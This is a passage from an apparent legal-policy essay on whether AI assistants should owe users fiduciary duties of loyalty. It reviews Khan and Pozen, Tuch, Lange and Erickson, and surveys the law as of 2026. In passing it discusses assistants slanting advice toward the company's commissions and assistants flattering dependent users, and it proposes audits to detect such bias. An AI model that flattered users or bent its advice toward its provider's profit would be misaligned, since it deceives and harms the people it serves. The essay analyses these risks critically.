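In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) made the best-known case against Balkin's proposal. They argued that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who often benefit from practices that harm users. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Pozen quoted a Delaware court's view that directors must "treat stockholder welfare as the only end" within their legal discretion. Many large technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, so he expected directors to keep putting shareholders ahead of users unless the law left them no choice.

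Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that directors have no discretion to break the law. If the law obliges a company to serve its users, directors who deliberately ignore that obligation can be liable, even if doing so is profitable. Financial companies already work under similar duties. Tuch's position is the more persuasive one when the duty is clear, but a vague duty leaves directors some discretion, which they can still use to favor shareholders.

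Khan and Pozen also argue that Facebook has little economic reason to put users first while only advertisers pay it. Tuch answers that a strong temptation is a good reason to impose a duty. Both points are sound, and together they suggest that a duty would need vigorous enforcement wherever the business model rewards breaching it. Khan and Pozen also worry that lawmakers would adopt the duty and neglect stronger reforms, such as changing the business model. Lange tries to avoid this by limiting the duty to assistants that people use over long periods and presenting it as an addition to other regulation.

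A user's interest is also hard to define. One bettor wants to win money and another wants an exciting evening, so the best advice for the first may be useless to the second. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) observes that earlier scholarship had not adequately explained what a duty of loyalty would require.

A court could sometimes ask whether the company's own profit had influenced the advice, without deciding what advice would have been best. An auditor could test this by comparing the assistant's answers with and without the company's commission in its instructions. A consistent difference would be evidence of disloyalty. The auditor would also need the training records to find a bias that both versions shared.

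Critics may also fear that a loyal assistant would become overprotective. Erickson answers that an adviser can inform people without controlling them. The assistant could answer a question about vaping and mention the risks, or suggest a helpline to someone who shows clear signs of a gambling problem.

Lange goes further and treats paternalism as a possible breach of another fiduciary duty, good faith. Suppose a developer makes its assistant challenge users more often because it thinks this is good for them, announces the change, and expects to lose money. Lange argues that the developer may still have exceeded its authority, especially if it overrides settings that users chose. In Lange's view, it should justify the change and, where possible, let users keep the old behaviour. Lange treats changes required by law or safety differently.

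This conflicts somewhat with Lange's claim that long use can change what people want. Users who have grown dependent on a flattering assistant may be the most likely to choose to keep it. Lange suggests that independent reviewers could check the developer's judgement about whether such a preference reflects impaired self-awareness. That would stop the company from deciding alone, but the reviewers would still have to overrule some users who insisted they were happy.

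### The law in 2026

According to a July 2026 paper by Erickson, fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI. Balkin's idea reached Congress in December 2018, when more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill to make online service providers fiduciaries for their users, but it didn't become law. In the debate that followed Khan and Pozen's article, LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* noted that no court had recognised an "information fiduciary", and argued that the idea would be more useful as a model for legislation.

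Newer rules mostly regulate particular practices. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. That disclosure had no effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. New York's and California's companion-app laws require reminders and suicide-prevention procedures, and New York's gambling proposal would restrict AI-customised offers. The SEC's 2023 proposal came closer to a duty of loyalty, since it would have made brokers eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in their software, but the agency withdrew it.

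Some AI providers may already owe their users a duty of loyalty because of the business they are in. For example, if a court decided that an assistant's answers amounted to personal investment advice, its provider could owe the duties that existing US law imposes on investment advisers or brokers.
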